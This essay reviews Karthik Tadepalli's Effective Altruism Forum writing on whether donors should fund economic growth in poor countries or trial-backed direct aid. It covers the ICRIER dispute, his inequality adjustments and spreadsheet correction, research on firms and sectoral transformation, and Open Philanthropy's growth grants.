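# Karthik Tadepalli on economic growth and direct aid in effective altruism

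## The 2020 argument for growth over trial-backed aid

Karthik Tadepalli is a development economist who writes about how donors can best help people in poor countries. He grew up in Bangalore, holds a PhD in economics from UC Berkeley, and is now a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI governance. He has also consulted for the charity evaluator GiveWell, though he does not speak for it. Since 2022 he has published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good per dollar. Much of his writing there addresses a dispute that began before he joined the forum, over whether donors should pay for cheap, tested help such as malaria nets or try to make poor economies grow faster.

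GiveWell researches charities, estimates how much good each does per dollar, and recommends the best to donors. It relies heavily on randomized controlled trials (RCTs), studies that assign people to an intervention by chance. If a lottery decides which villages get malaria nets, the two groups of villages should otherwise differ only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later difference in child deaths to the nets. Kaushik Basu (2020) notes that many researchers treat RCTs as the gold standard for establishing causes.

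Effective altruists came to favour cheap health programmes partly because of this evidence and partly because a dollar does so much good for the very poor. On the common assumption that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, someone who consumes a hundredth as much as an average American gets a hundred times as much good from an extra dollar. This value of a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, 100X, is called the cash benchmark. In *Economic policy in poor countries*, John Halstead estimates that GiveWell's top charities do about ten times as much good per dollar as this benchmark.

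### The argument from national income

Halstead thinks donors can do even better than that. In January 2020 he and Hauke Hillebrandt published a long forum post, *Growth and the case against randomista development*. "Randomista development" is their term for development work that evaluates and promotes interventions testable by RCTs. The term includes vaccine research and the crop science behind the Green Revolution, but they object only to spending on direct interventions, which deliver a good or service to poor people. They want more spent on growth interventions, which are research, advocacy or programmes meant to raise the growth rate of low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), those below the World Bank's high-income line.

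They start from the link between national income and how well people live. GDP leaves out leisure, inequality and early death, so they use a broader welfare measure that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built in 2016 to include all three. France has about 60% of US income per head but 92% of US welfare on this measure. Across countries, though, the measure and GDP per head correlate at 0.96. Poverty is also linked to income, as no country with a median income above $5,000 has more than 2.5% of its people living on under $1.90 a day.

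Next they ask what made some countries rich. Danes are not better off than Ugandans because Denmark ran more deworming campaigns, and nobody credits such programmes with the rise of South Korea or Vietnam. In a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states who had escaped poverty, three named help from an NGO as the reason. (Hillebrandt and Halstead concede that people may not notice such help, or may prefer to credit themselves.)

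This step is weaker than it seems. An intervention's share in explaining the gap between countries depends on how widely it has been tried, so a cheap programme can do a great deal of good per dollar and still explain almost none of Denmark's growth. Julian Jamison, an economist at the University of Exeter who has published both RCTs and other kinds of study, replied that Denmark grew without deworming, but that deworming might still have been a better use of its money than most of what it did. Hillebrandt and Halstead accept that growth could matter enormously and still be a poor thing to fund if donors have too little chance of changing policy, so their case rests on a calculation of what the attempt would cost and how likely it is to succeed.

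### A large prize at long odds

Their calculation relies on the work of Lant Pritchett, a development economist and longtime critic of the turn to trials. In *Randomizing Development*, Pritchett (2019) argued that poverty falls when a whole country changes, through a more productive economy, a more capable and responsive state, and more equal treatment of its people. He and his colleagues had estimated the monetary value of part of that change. They looked for breaks in each country's growth trend and calculated the present value (future gains discounted to today's money) of the extra output that followed, compared with business as usual. These growth episodes typically last 10 to 30 years.

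Pritchett (2019), in *The Debate about RCTs in Development is Over*, compared episodes of faster and slower growth with the Graduation approach, which gives very poor households an asset, training, savings support and some money to live on. It is among the best-tested anti-poverty programmes, and it returned about $1,700 for each $1,000 spent. If Ethiopia spent $1 billion on it, the gain would be $1.7 billion, or $17 for each of its 100 million people. India's growth acceleration of 2002 was worth about 100 times that amount per person, and Brazil's slowdown after 1980 cost about 1,000 times that amount per person.

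Those ratios compare the sizes of benefits, not returns on money, since nobody can buy India's acceleration for $1 billion. To estimate returns, Hillebrandt and Halstead calculate how small a chance of causing growth would be enough to justify the spending. They assume the world's economists cost $300 billion between 1960 and 2010. The Graduation approach, at the 1.6-fold return they use here, would have turned that into $480 billion. China's acceleration from 1977 was worth $14 trillion, so economists would have produced more value than the programme if their only effect had been to raise the chance of China's reforms by 4 percentage points. They do the same calculation for the International Monetary Fund, at $60 billion over fifty years, and say a 7% chance of averting one $1 trillion crisis would be enough, though matching the 1.6-fold return would take nearly 10%. These are averages over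 whole institutions, and they say it "remains to be seen" whether the next dollar would do as well.

Their worked example, which is closer to a donor's position, is the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a Delhi think tank that the Ford Foundation supported. Pritchett credits it with helping to prepare India's reforms, and he supposes that Ford gave $36 million. The expected gain is the chance that the gift created an effective think tank, times the chance that the think tank caused the growth episode, times the value of the episode.

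| Case | Gift creates the think tank | Think tank brings the growth | Value of the episode | Expected gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pritchett, optimistic | 50% | 10% | $3.57 trillion (India) | about $4,960 |
| Pritchett, pessimistic | 10% | 1% | $3.57 trillion (India) | about $100 |
| Hillebrandt and Halstead, cautious | 10% | 1% | $455 billion (Vietnam, 1989) | about $13 |

In the optimistic case, growth outperforms the Graduation approach, which returns $1.70 per dollar, by a factor of 2,918. The cautious case uses the median growth episode from Pritchett's sample and a stronger comparison, the charity Malaria Consortium, which the authors rate at roughly three times the Graduation approach, or about $5.40 per dollar. Growth still outperforms it by a factor of about 2.4.

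So nearly all of the advantage comes from the assumed odds and the choice of episode. In the cautious case, the combined chance of success is one in 1,000, and growth does worse than Malaria Consortium if that chance falls below about one in 2,300. Nobody has measured these probabilities nearly that precisely. The model also leaves out reforms that backfire, although the authors acknowledge that economists contributed to some of the growth collapses since 1945.

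This makes it hard to tell how strong a claim the post is making. Hillebrandt and Halstead accurately call their main claims "quite weak". They say that prominent economists make plausible arguments for growth, that effective altruists have neglected these arguments, and that someone should check them. All of that could be true even if growth turned out to be less cost-effective than direct aid. They also make the stronger prediction that about four person-years of research would uncover donation opportunities substantially better than GiveWell's top charities. Elsewhere they write that growth advocacy can "often be orders of magnitude more cost-effective" than direct funding, which only their optimistic case supports.

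Alexander Berger of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commenting under the post, objected to counting raw dollars of GDP, because a dollar matters less to someone who already has more, and growth makes people richer over time. In raw dollars, he pointed out, looser zoning rules that raised US GDP by 5% would be worth six times India's growth episodes combined. Halstead replied that many of the big accelerations began in extremely poor countries, and that he expected growth to beat trial-backed aid even after adjusting for income. In *Inequality is a (small) problem for EA and economic growth*, Tadepalli (2022) set out to estimate the further discount needed when growth is unequal.

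### Can a donor buy reform?

Some economists doubt that anyone knows how to produce growth. Chris Blattman has said the case for growth advocacy "has to be made partly on faith", and Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who won the Nobel prize for their work with RCTs, hold that economists know very little about how to raise growth. Pritchett, whom Hillebrandt and Halstead quote at length, answers that China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia each announced policy changes based on economic evidence, made them, and then grew much faster, while Venezuela ignored the warnings and collapsed. On this view, advice can be worth having even if it doesn't work everywhere. This seems a fair reply to the claim that economists know nothing, but it doesn't show how much difference an outside donor makes.

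Jamison objected that he can write a cheque for malaria nets and be confident that something will change, but he cannot write one for "growth reform in the developing world". A philanthropist can't cut tariffs or privatise farms. He asked how an outside donor would have persuaded Mao, who ran China until 1976, to change course. A Brazilian commenter living in Chile worried that voters in democracies often reject pro-market policies and would see foreign-funded advocates of them as "greedy gringos" out to exploit the country.

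Halstead's best reply drew on Open Philanthropy's own funding of policy advocacy in the United States, which rested on the reasoning that a small chance of changing, say, planning law in California can justify the cost. Alexander Berger had argued that much of this work probably matched the cash benchmark. If so, Halstead reasoned, similar work in Kenya should do far better, since the people it helps are so much poorer. Jamison was not convinced that American policy work would get close to the higher bar set by GiveWell's top charities, about ten times the cash benchmark. He added that most poor countries have much smaller populations than the US and less stable governments, so a reform reaches fewer people and may not last, and effective altruists would first have to build local knowledge and contacts in each one. He still suspected that policy work is more cost-effective in poor countries,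 but he didn't think the factor of 100 applied to it.

### The dispute over ICRIER

Jamison raised doubts about the worked example after reading ICRIER's twentieth-anniversary report, in which the think tank thanked Ford for $250,000, not $36 million. Its endowment in 2002 was just over $2 million. Jamison noted that a smaller gift would make the return look even better, but he found no sign in the report that ICRIER claimed a part in the reforms, and no mention of the 1991 crisis or the 1993 acceleration. The closest thing to a contribution was a 1985 book by an affiliate, I.J. Ahluwalia, that may have influenced policy.

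Jamison thought the think tank's influence was plausibly about one in a million, compared with 1% in Pritchett's pessimistic case. At that figure, the $36 million gift returns about one cent per dollar. If the gift was $250,000, it returns about $1.40 per dollar, which is close to the Graduation approach and well below Malaria Consortium. Halstead said he had not checked the ICRIER figures and that the example was only illustrative, because economists had influenced policy in many other countries. That is a reasonable defense of the broad argument, but it leaves the post's one example of a philanthropic grant producing growth without a reliable cost or a documented effect.

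Pritchett still uses it in *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*. He puts Ford's spending in the tens of millions of dollars and India's gain at about $2 trillion, and says that if the think tank raised the chance of that outcome by only 1 percent, "1 percent of 2 trillion is a big number." He describes growth work as "low cost, low probability lottery tickets with huge upsides".

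### What trials add

In the same piece, Pritchett says that 80% of development effort should go to national development, with 80% of that share going to growth. The other 20% should go to programmes that soften the effects of a lack of national development. He thinks philanthropists now have these proportions backwards. He traces this to the World Bank's dollar-a-day poverty line of 1990 and the Millennium Development Goals of 2000, which he says narrowed the aim of development from "India becomes the UK" to targets such as less malaria. RCTs became popular only afterwards, as a way to show that programmes met such targets. He guesses that they have improved results per dollar by between 0% and 2%, partly because findings from one place are a poor guide to effects in another. In his own work on four topics, the average of many countries' trials predicted the effect in a given country less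 well than non-experimental data from that country did.

In *Randomization in the tropics revisited*, Angus Deaton describes an attitude that both men dislike. A senior manager at a large foundation admitted to him that some trial results were probably wrong and most applied only narrowly, but was content because RCTs were more rigorous than anything else.

Jamison argued that critics of RCTs confuse a trial with what it tests. "Research is not policy", he wrote, and the point of many RCTs is to persuade governments, which can then act at national scale. He also thought trials could test more of economic policy than Halstead allowed. For example, a government could subsidise foreign investment in some regions but not others and compare the results. Halstead doubted that such an experiment would teach much, and thought twentieth-century history had already settled questions such as whether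 to break up collective farms. Some aid agencies are now trying Jamison's approach. The *SIEL Growth Learning Agenda* (2026), from the research group Innovations for Poverty Action, encourages staff at Britain's foreign ministry to run impact evaluations of their economic development programmes.

Halstead also objects that GiveWell's case for deworming as a way to raise incomes rests on a single disputed trial in Kenya. Jamison, who once reviewed the question for GiveWell, thinks other studies of childhood health make an income gain of around 10% plausible. He also showed that a tested programme can easily have a huge benefit-cost ratio. If saving a life costs under $5,000 and governments typically value a life at $5 million, the benefit is more than a thousand times the cost.

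### The search for something to fund

Founders Pledge, the donor advisory charity where Halstead then worked, looked for the opportunities the post predicted. That October, Clare and Goth (2020) reported in *Can we drive development at scale* that growth benefits people in the long run, but that there is little agreement on which interventions would produce it. They expected further research to be slow and expensive, and made no recommendations.

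Halstead and Jamison drew different lessons from this. By Halstead's account, his team spent about six months of staff time, found seven organisations worth investigating further, and stopped because it could not promise to move enough money to justify the work. He remained more than 95% sure that four person-years of research would be enough to find giving opportunities better than GiveWell's top charities. Jamison agreed that someone should look, but doubted that anything fantastic would appear after four years, "or quite possibly ever". He asked Halstead to take one or two of the candidates and put rough numbers on them. Halstead said he would like to but no longer had the time, so the case remained open to Tadepalli's later complaint that it was too abstract for a donor to act on.

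## How much inequality reduces the value of growth

In an August 2022 post that mentions Hillebrandt and Halstead's essay, Tadepalli considered the objection that growth doesn't reach everyone equally. Effective altruists had largely ignored this objection, and their forum had no tag for inequality until he created one. He wanted to know how much this unequal distribution reduces the value of growth.

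His argument doesn't depend on valuing equality. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of wellbeing however people divide it, still has to ask who gets the money, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Tadepalli imagines an economy of two people, Alice with $80 and Bob with $20. Each person's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of their income, and society's is the sum of the two. GDP then grows by $10. If they split the gain equally, total wellbeing rises by ln(85/80) + ln(25/20), or about 0.28. If they split it in proportion to what they already have, it rises by ln(88/80) + ln(22/20), or about 0.19. GDP grows by the same amount in both cases, but the second is worth a third less. (Tadepalli's text gives Alice $7 and Bob $3 in the second case, while his sum uses $8 and $2, which is the proportional split. With $7 and $3 the answer would be 0.22.)

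### Two ways to value a raise

Under logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln(c), where c is a person's income or consumption, equal percentage gains are worth the same to everyone. A 10% raise adds ln(1.1), about 0.095, whether the person starts on $500 or $50,000. Tadepalli finds this implausible and prefers isoelastic utility:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here η (eta) controls how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. As η approaches 1, the formula turns into ln(c). Tadepalli uses 1.5, citing studies that infer η from people's decisions.

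With η = 1.5 the formula simplifies to 2 − 2/√c. A raise from $500 to $550 adds about 0.0042 to utility, and a raise from $50,000 to $55,000 adds about 0.00042, so the same 10% raise is worth ten times as much to the poorer person. An extra dollar does 1,000 times as much good at $500 as at $50,000, compared with 100 times under logarithmic utility.

Tadepalli adds that GiveWell uses η = 1.59, but that value is for setting its discount rate, which compares income now with income later. Nico, a researcher at Founders Pledge, points out that both organisations use a different η to compare income gains across programmes. So GiveWell's practice only partially supports using 1.5 here.

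### From 45X to 169X

Tadepalli applied these ideas to a model that Tom Davidson had built at Open Philanthropy a month earlier. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022) estimates the good that a dollar of research and development (R&D) does by raising incomes around the world. It measures this good in multiples of X, where 1X is the value of giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. The cash benchmark of 100X is therefore the value of giving a dollar to someone earning $500 a year.

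Davidson starts with a simplified version in which the world spends $2 trillion a year on R&D and productivity grows by 1% a year. An extra $20 billion for one year would raise that year's growth to 1.01%, leaving everyone's income 0.01% higher afterwards. For 8 billion people over 50 years, that is worth as much as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10% for one year. Giving the $20 billion to people living on $500 a year, at $50 each, would do the same.

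The full model counts benefits over a longer period, but it assumes that new ideas get harder to find, so the boost to incomes fades. Three other adjustments account for most of the difference from the simple version. Davidson credits R&D with only 40% of productivity growth, assumes 30% of the gains never spread worldwide, and multiplies the result by 1.5 because higher productivity also leads people to invest in more machines. The final estimate for R&D is 45X, a little under half as good as cash.

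Tadepalli wanted to estimate the value of faster productivity growth, whatever its cause, so he removed the 0.4 and 0.7 factors. Dividing 45X by their product, 0.28, gives about 161X, close to the 169X he reports. He then made two separate adjustments for inequality.

| Calculation | Value of growth | Reduction | Relative to cash at 100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, same percentage gain for everyone | 169X | none | 1.69 times |
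| η = 1.5 | 130X | 23% (he says 25%) | 1.30 times |
| Logarithmic utility, gains divided as in the US since 1976 | 108X | 36% | 1.08 times |

The last row uses estimates of how much each income group in the US gained, by the economists Thomas Blanchet, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman.

Tadepalli calculated the 36% loss from unequal growth with logarithmic utility, but the loss changes with η, so the two reductions can't simply be multiplied together. In a comment he put the loss at 24% under isoelastic utility, because the first part of a large raise then makes up more of its total value. Applying 24% to 130X gives about 99X, almost exactly as good as cash, instead of the 83X that the original 36% would give.

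The 169X figure is based on the cost of R&D and on the assumptions that this spending produces all productivity growth and that the gains reach everyone. It doesn't evaluate an actual growth programme, so it doesn't show that growth beats cash. A commenter objected that nobody can judge cost-effectiveness without knowing what an intervention costs, and Tadepalli agreed that he was "not rigorously comparing" growth with direct aid.

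This also explains a footnote in his *What do we really know about growth in LMICs?* (2023), which cites Davidson's finding that promoting growth is about half as effective as cash transfers. That finding is the original 45X estimate, which still includes the discounts for R&D. Tadepalli praises the method there, but thinks funding general R&D "isn't even close" to the best way to raise growth in poor countries.

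Cash is also a low bar. In 2019 Open Philanthropy raised its bar to roughly 1,000X, about the level of GiveWell's top charities. Growth, at 169X, falls well short of that even before adjusting for inequality.

### The spreadsheet error

Tadepalli reported a much larger effect in his original post, *Inequality is a problem for EA and economic growth*. He claimed that setting η to 1.5 cut the value of growth by 90%, from 169X to 16X, and that even 1.3, lower than any estimate he had found in the literature, cut it to 41X. He concluded that inequality should make donors favour programmes aimed at the extreme poor.

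Alexander Berger found a mistake in the spreadsheet. The model divides the wellbeing that growth produces by the wellbeing that a dollar produces when given directly to someone. Tadepalli had switched the first quantity to isoelastic utility but left the second in logarithms, so raising η reduced only the first. When Berger used isoelastic utility for both, he got 130X.

Tadepalli replied that Berger was "absolutely right". He added "(small)" to the title, put a note about the error at the top, and rewrote the conclusion to say that inequality could matter in close comparisons but wouldn't change the estimates by an order of magnitude. The corrected post still calls the effect of η "tremendous" in one place.

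### Does the 23% measure inequality?

Even the corrected figure is hard to interpret. Davidson's model gives everyone the world's average income. This makes no difference under logarithmic utility, where only percentage gains matter, but it matters a great deal with η = 1.5. If everyone alive at a given time has the same income, the 23% reduction comes from differences in income over time, not from gaps between rich and poor. Future people are richer than people today, so their gains count for less.

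The comparison with cash also depends on logarithmic utility, because the 100X figure assumes it. Davidson's simulation measures the benefits of R&D against giving a dollar to someone on the world average income, about $10,000 a year. Someone on $500 a year benefits 20 times as much from that dollar under logarithmic utility, but about 89 times as much with η = 1.5. If the 130X is still measured against a dollar to the average person, growth is worth roughly 0.3 times as much as cash to the very poor, rather than 1.3 times. That is probably too low, because the model leaves out the poor people whose income gains count most with η = 1.5. But it suggests that the loss relative to cash is much larger than a quarter.

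Berger had warned that it would "really matter" whether the calculation used the global average, the median or the poverty level. Tadepalli agreed and thought it would be better to redo the work with income data.

Berger also argued that a high η is a bad guide to decisions, even if it correctly describes what people get from their own spending. Suppose the UK has an average income of $40,000 and gives 0.7% of its income as aid to people on $400. With η = 1.5, a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to the recipients as to the average Briton. If British GDP falls by 1% and aid falls with it, the lost aid does seven times as much harm as the lost income does in Britain, so an analyst who counted only British consumption would miss most of the damage. Trade, research and migration also carry benefits from rich to poor, and Berger doubted that anyone could account for them all.

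Tadepalli first answered that policies with such spillovers should be judged mainly by their effects on poor countries. After Berger explained that the problem was practical, Tadepalli accepted it as a good enough reason to choose logarithmic utility. This removes most of the reason for the 130X figure but leaves the 36% figure in place.

### From the United States to poor countries

The 36% depends on who gained from American growth. Over the period Tadepalli used, the incomes of the poorer half grew by about 50%, while average income grew by about 90%. He acknowledges that this growth was exceptionally unequal, but thinks the discount is reasonable for the world as a whole because the US is about as unequal as the largest countries. China, India and Indonesia are slightly more equal, and Brazil is much less so. He would discount growth further in LMICs that are more unequal than the US.

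This argument is mistaken because the discount depends on how inequality changes, not on how high it is. Under logarithmic utility, growth in a very unequal country is worth as much as Davidson's model implies if everyone's income grows by the same percentage. The model already assumes this proportional split, which is the worse of the two cases in the Alice and Bob example. The 36% figure arises because poorer Americans' incomes grew by a smaller percentage than richer Americans'. Brazil's high inequality therefore doesn't show that its growth should be discounted more. To show that, Tadepalli would need to know whose incomes rose fastest there.

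Berger made a similar objection about the future. Inequality in the US rose to a historically unusual level during those decades, and he would be surprised if it kept rising throughout the decades or centuries the model covers. He also thought the model was too rough for a correction of this size to mean much. In a shorter summary, *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), Davidson says the 45X could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, a range that easily includes a 36% reduction.

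The model is also a poor guide to reform in a single poor country. It estimates the value of a small boost to productivity everywhere, and its assumptions about productivity growth come from US data. A successful reform in a country where the average income is $1,000 would mostly benefit people far below the world average. Tadepalli suggested to Berger that a high η might still be useful for judging growth advocacy in such places. A high η would also weaken the case for growth less there. Moving from logarithmic utility to η = 1.5 lowers the value of an extra dollar to someone with an income of $1,000, relative to someone with $500, by about 29%. For someone with the world average income of $10,000, the drop is 78%.

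Inequality's effect on the value of growth doesn't settle the choice between growth and direct aid. A 36% reduction would lower growth's advantage from 2,918-fold to nearly 1,900-fold in Hillebrandt and Halstead's optimistic case, and from 2.4-fold to about 1.5-fold in their cautious case.

He also considered whether donors should try to reduce inequality directly. If a dollar does more good for the poor, moving money to them raises total wellbeing, and he was sympathetic to large-scale redistribution. But he called this a conjecture, because nobody knows well enough how redistribution affects growth. Banerjee and Duflo found in 2003 that changes in inequality in either direction were associated with slower growth, and Tadepalli took this to mean that no universal rule was possible.

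Commenters thought Tadepalli was underrating growth. One calculated that the world's entire aid budget, about $180 billion a year, would give each of 500 million extremely poor people an extra dollar a day, which would still leave them very poor. Tadepalli replied that he wasn't interested in dismissing growth, and that if it still beat targeted programmes after a heavy discount, "then so be it". At the time, he still believed the discount was 90%. He was annoyed that effective altruists so rarely explained the steps between advocating a policy and getting growth, and he promised to write about that next.

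## What a donor could do to raise growth

In December 2023, Tadepalli addressed the missing steps between policy and growth in *What do we really know about growth in LMICs?*, the first of three posts. He asked why the popular argument for growth had led to so few projects, and concluded that effective altruists thought about growth too abstractly. For example, a donor can't evaluate a proposal to "lobby for general economic liberalization" because it specifies no policy, country or budget.

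In the comments he rejected what he called the "Lant Pritchett view", that donors should push hard for general economic reform. He thought that advocating such reform was not a useful path to growth and that effective altruists seemed to know of no other, but he didn't say that the reform itself fails. The label is a little unfair to Pritchett, whose main example was a grant to a particular think tank, but it fits much of the 2020 post.

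Tadepalli also leaves out institutions, such as courts and systems of government. He accepts that a large body of research finds them important for development, but he doesn't believe the topic will yield promising interventions. He gives no argument for this, and one commenter asked what had convinced him, since several organisations already work on institutional reform. This is a big omission because many of the measures he discusses, such as highways and worker training, need a government that can carry them out.

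Tadepalli wanted readers with "an entrepreneurial eye" to look for a bottleneck in the research and design something to relieve it. He wasn't proposing projects himself.

### Moving workers out of farming

The first post is about sectoral transformation, the movement of workers from agriculture into manufacturing and services. Tadepalli says every country that became rich went through it. About 2% of American workers now farm, compared with 45% of Indian workers.

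Education accounts for about 20% of the movement of workers out of farming worldwide. Schooling can make a large difference because half of this movement comes from young people starting work outside farming, rather than from older workers changing jobs. When educated people leave, farm labour becomes scarcer and farm wages probably rise, which encourages their less educated neighbours to stay. The 20% figure already allows for this effect.

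But moving workers out of farming doesn't always raise growth. When China expanded its universities, more people moved from farming into services, and incomes grew more slowly than they would have without that shift. The 20% figure measures only education's effect on where people work, so a donor would still need to know how education affects incomes and what it costs.

Farm workers in poor countries earn much less than other workers, but people who switch sectors gain only 8–40% of the average wage gap. Most of the gap probably exists because farm workers have less skill and schooling, not because barriers such as the cost of migrating keep them from better jobs, as many aid programmes assume. A programme that only moves people would therefore do little for their pay or for national output, and Tadepalli prefers education and job training.

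The economist David Lagakos has questioned this kind of evidence because people who switch may live on the edge of a city, where they can easily do both kinds of work. Their gains may then be a poor guide to the gains from moving permanently to a distant city. Tadepalli thinks people who switch are more likely to be those with the most to gain, in which case others would gain even less. He says in the main text that he considers the matter settled, but in a footnote he calls it "not a settled question", which seems closer to the truth.

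The evidence on better farming is also mixed. Higher yields let a country feed itself with fewer farmers, but they can also make farming pay well enough that people stay. One study of the Green Revolution found large income gains, while another found no income gains and a fall in urbanisation. Tadepalli thinks both studies have serious flaws. He expects better farming to free workers for other jobs if it saves labour or if the country trades little food. Farms in rich countries use 300 to 800 times as many machines and other purchased inputs as farms in poor ones, which accounts for two-thirds of the difference in their productivity. Poor countries also pay more for these inputs, so he thinks lower prices would do the most to close the gap.

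### Helping firms grow

Tadepalli thinks firms are the most useful place to look for growth interventions. In *Want Growth?*, an essay for Asterisk magazine that covers much of the series' research, he calls them a "missing middle" between household aid and national reform. A country's output is the sum of what its firms produce, so output grows if the number of firms rises, the average firm grows, or fast-growing firms gain market share. This breakdown is true by definition and doesn't explain what makes firms grow, but economists can study that question within a single country.

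Tadepalli starts with a comparison of firms at different ages by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow. On average, American firms that survive for ten years have tripled their workforce, while Indian firms that survive for twenty have expanded theirs by only 20%. In India, 97% of firms have fewer than ten employees. The comparison doesn't show why Indian firms grow less, and part of the difference may come from one-person businesses whose owners never planned to expand.

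His third post, from February 2024, covers research on labour markets that supports that explanation. Self-employed people in poor countries move into wage jobs at about the same rate as unemployed people, and earn similar wages when they do. In one experiment, researchers hired large numbers of workers from randomly chosen Indian villages. Local wages rose in the busy farming season but not in the slack season, which suggests that many villagers had wanted paid work then and couldn't find it. The researchers estimated that at least 24% of slack-season self-employment exists only because people can't find jobs.

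Tadepalli applies this figure to an African country where 77% of workers are self-employed. Adding 24% of that group to the official rate of 6% gives a true unemployment rate of about 25%. He admits this is a loose extrapolation, and the slack season in Indian villages is a poor guide to a whole year in an African economy. But the underlying finding helps explain why small loans to tiny businesses have had so little effect on average, and why he would rather help larger firms hire.

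Three of the studies he cites show how firms might improve:

- **Boat-builders in Kerala, India.** This was a natural experiment, based on the spread of mobile phones. Fishermen had usually bought boats from the builder in their own village, however good he was. Phones let them compare fish prices, so they sold their catch in other villages and met other builders. Within six years the number of builders fell by 60%, and the survivors took over the sales and workers.
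- **Rug makers in Egypt.** Researchers randomly gave some firms the chance to export. Those firms became more profitable by making better rugs. When the researchers asked for rugs of a standard quality, the exporters also made them faster than the other firms did, so they had become more skilled.
- **Textile firms in India.** In another RCT, a global consultancy trained managers free of charge. The firms wasted less material, produced more per worker and improved their quality. The estimated gain in profit exceeded what the consultancy would normally have charged.

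The rug, textile and village studies all used random assignment, so Hillebrandt and Halstead's categories of growth work and trial-backed work overlap. The studies also support Jamison in his dispute with Halstead over how much trials can test. Tadepalli wants economists to bring the rigour of trials to more ambitious questions.

Trials of firms can't show how much a country will grow, because a trained firm may expand partly by taking customers from untrained ones, as the best boat-builders took customers from the rest. The economy gains when production moves to better firms, but by less than those firms' extra sales. Tadepalli acknowledged in his first post that almost any cost-effectiveness estimate for a growth intervention would need a model of the whole economy. He doesn't offer such a model for management training or export support.

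Some of Tadepalli's remedies are too expensive for most donors. He suspects that the biggest barrier is the small market most firms can reach, since a firm with few possible customers has little reason to improve. In one trial, Ugandan maize farmers invested in quality only once they could sell to buyers who paid more for it. He recommends better transport, and notes that India's national highway programme helped productive firms gain market share. Only a government could pay for a project of that size. A donor could more easily fund management training, introductions to foreign buyers, or an online trading platform like one that raised farm revenues in Uganda.

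### Changing rich countries' rules

In *Long-distance development policy*, Tadepalli (2025) suggested that donors could also help poor countries by changing policy in rich ones. He drew on the economist Nathan Nunn, who argues that rich countries give aid to poor countries while harming them through trade and migration rules.

Their clearest example is a 2003 duty on Vietnamese catfish, which followed a complaint by fish farmers in Mississippi. World Trade Organization rules allow "anti-dumping" duties on goods that a foreign producer sells for less than at home, and these can be ten times as high as ordinary tariffs. Vietnamese households that had specialised in catfish lost 40% of their income per person. Nunn says no aid programme has been found to change incomes by that much. But the 40% is the loss to one specialised group, and it doesn't measure what a donor would have to spend to prevent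 such a duty.

Tadepalli also proposes easier business visas. Ethiopians need a visa in advance for almost every country, which makes it hard for their firms to find foreign customers. One study estimates that visa restrictions lower welfare in the worst-affected countries by as much as 5%. His third proposal is to lower the fees on money that migrants send home. They send $781 billion a year, and transfer companies keep 6–7% of it, or about $50 billion. Governments could connect their payment systems, as the US and Mexico have done, or make it easier for new companies to compete.

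A commenter, David T, replied that trade and migration are neither neglected nor easy to change. Free trade already has rich backers, including George Soros and the Koch brothers, and immigration faces loud opposition in many countries. He thought remittance fees might be more neglected, but he also thought they were high mainly because it is expensive to get cash to people in remote places without bank accounts. If so, new rules would recover only part of the $50 billion. Tadepalli had already conceded that the receiving countries would have to make some of the changes.

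Tadepalli anticipates the objection about politics, arguing that a narrow technical change can avoid the wider fight over immigration. He points to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on details such as which occupations qualify for faster work visas, but admits he doesn't know whether it is a model of effective advocacy. The example shows that such work is possible, but not that it succeeds or needs more money, and Open Philanthropy already pays for part of it. His reasoning also undermines his decision to leave out institutions, because a small court reform in Kenya might likewise avoid a wider fight over government.

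### The missing estimates

A commenter on the 2023 post asked Tadepalli for the benefit-cost ratio of any programme that promotes sectoral transformation, and gave 2.4 for cash transfers in Kenya as a comparison. Tadepalli said he knew of no such estimates, because academic papers rarely study something a donor could fund, and those that do leave out the cost. He was optimistic about agricultural research, for which the commenter had found a ratio of 33.

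In 2025 Tadepalli wrote that he had not compared his policy proposals with GiveWell's top charities, "nor do I think such a comparison would be interesting". He thought most sceptics doubted that donors could change American policy at all, and he offered the proposals as a provocation. But a donor who accepts that it is possible still has to choose between a visa campaign and malaria nets, which requires at least rough estimates of the campaign's cost, chance of success and benefit. Tadepalli's proposals are much more specific than "liberalization", but they give a donor little more basis for comparing growth with direct aid than the 2020 post did.

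When Brobin (2026) asked the forum *Why do EAs focus on global health over global development?*, Tadepalli replied on 19 March that the evidence for malaria nets and similar programmes is much stronger than for virtually any development programme, with more studies and RCTs. He added that health programmes are cheap because they deliver simple goods such as nets and pills, while the development programmes that work tend to need more attention to each person.

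His answer is partly historical. GiveWell was looking for the cheapest and best-tested programmes, and others followed it. Global health researchers were also more used to measuring cost-effectiveness, so good estimates were easier to find. Estimates for growth programmes are lacking partly because of what researchers chose to measure, so their absence isn't evidence that these programmes do badly, though it leaves donors with little reason to think they do better than health programmes.

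### A funder tries it

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has gone ahead without such estimates. In October 2024 it announced that it would spend at least $30 million on growth over three years (O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Latham-Proença and Kim, 2024, *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*). It had been sceptical that a private donor could help, but two years of research, interviews with more than 50 experts and two trial grants changed its mind.

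The larger success so far is in Tamil Nadu, an Indian state of 76 million people. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 so that Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to India's government, could leave his university job and advise the state full time with a research team. The state has adopted two of the team's proposals for its electricity market, including one that separates power generation from distribution. These proposals are specific advice, in Tadepalli's distinction between general and specific advice. Open Philanthropy expects them to lower energy prices and increase investment. It renewed the grant in April 2024 so that the team could also advise Punjab. The other trial grant went to ODI, a British think tank, which worked with Sri Lankan experts on 27 policy proposals after the country's economic crisis.

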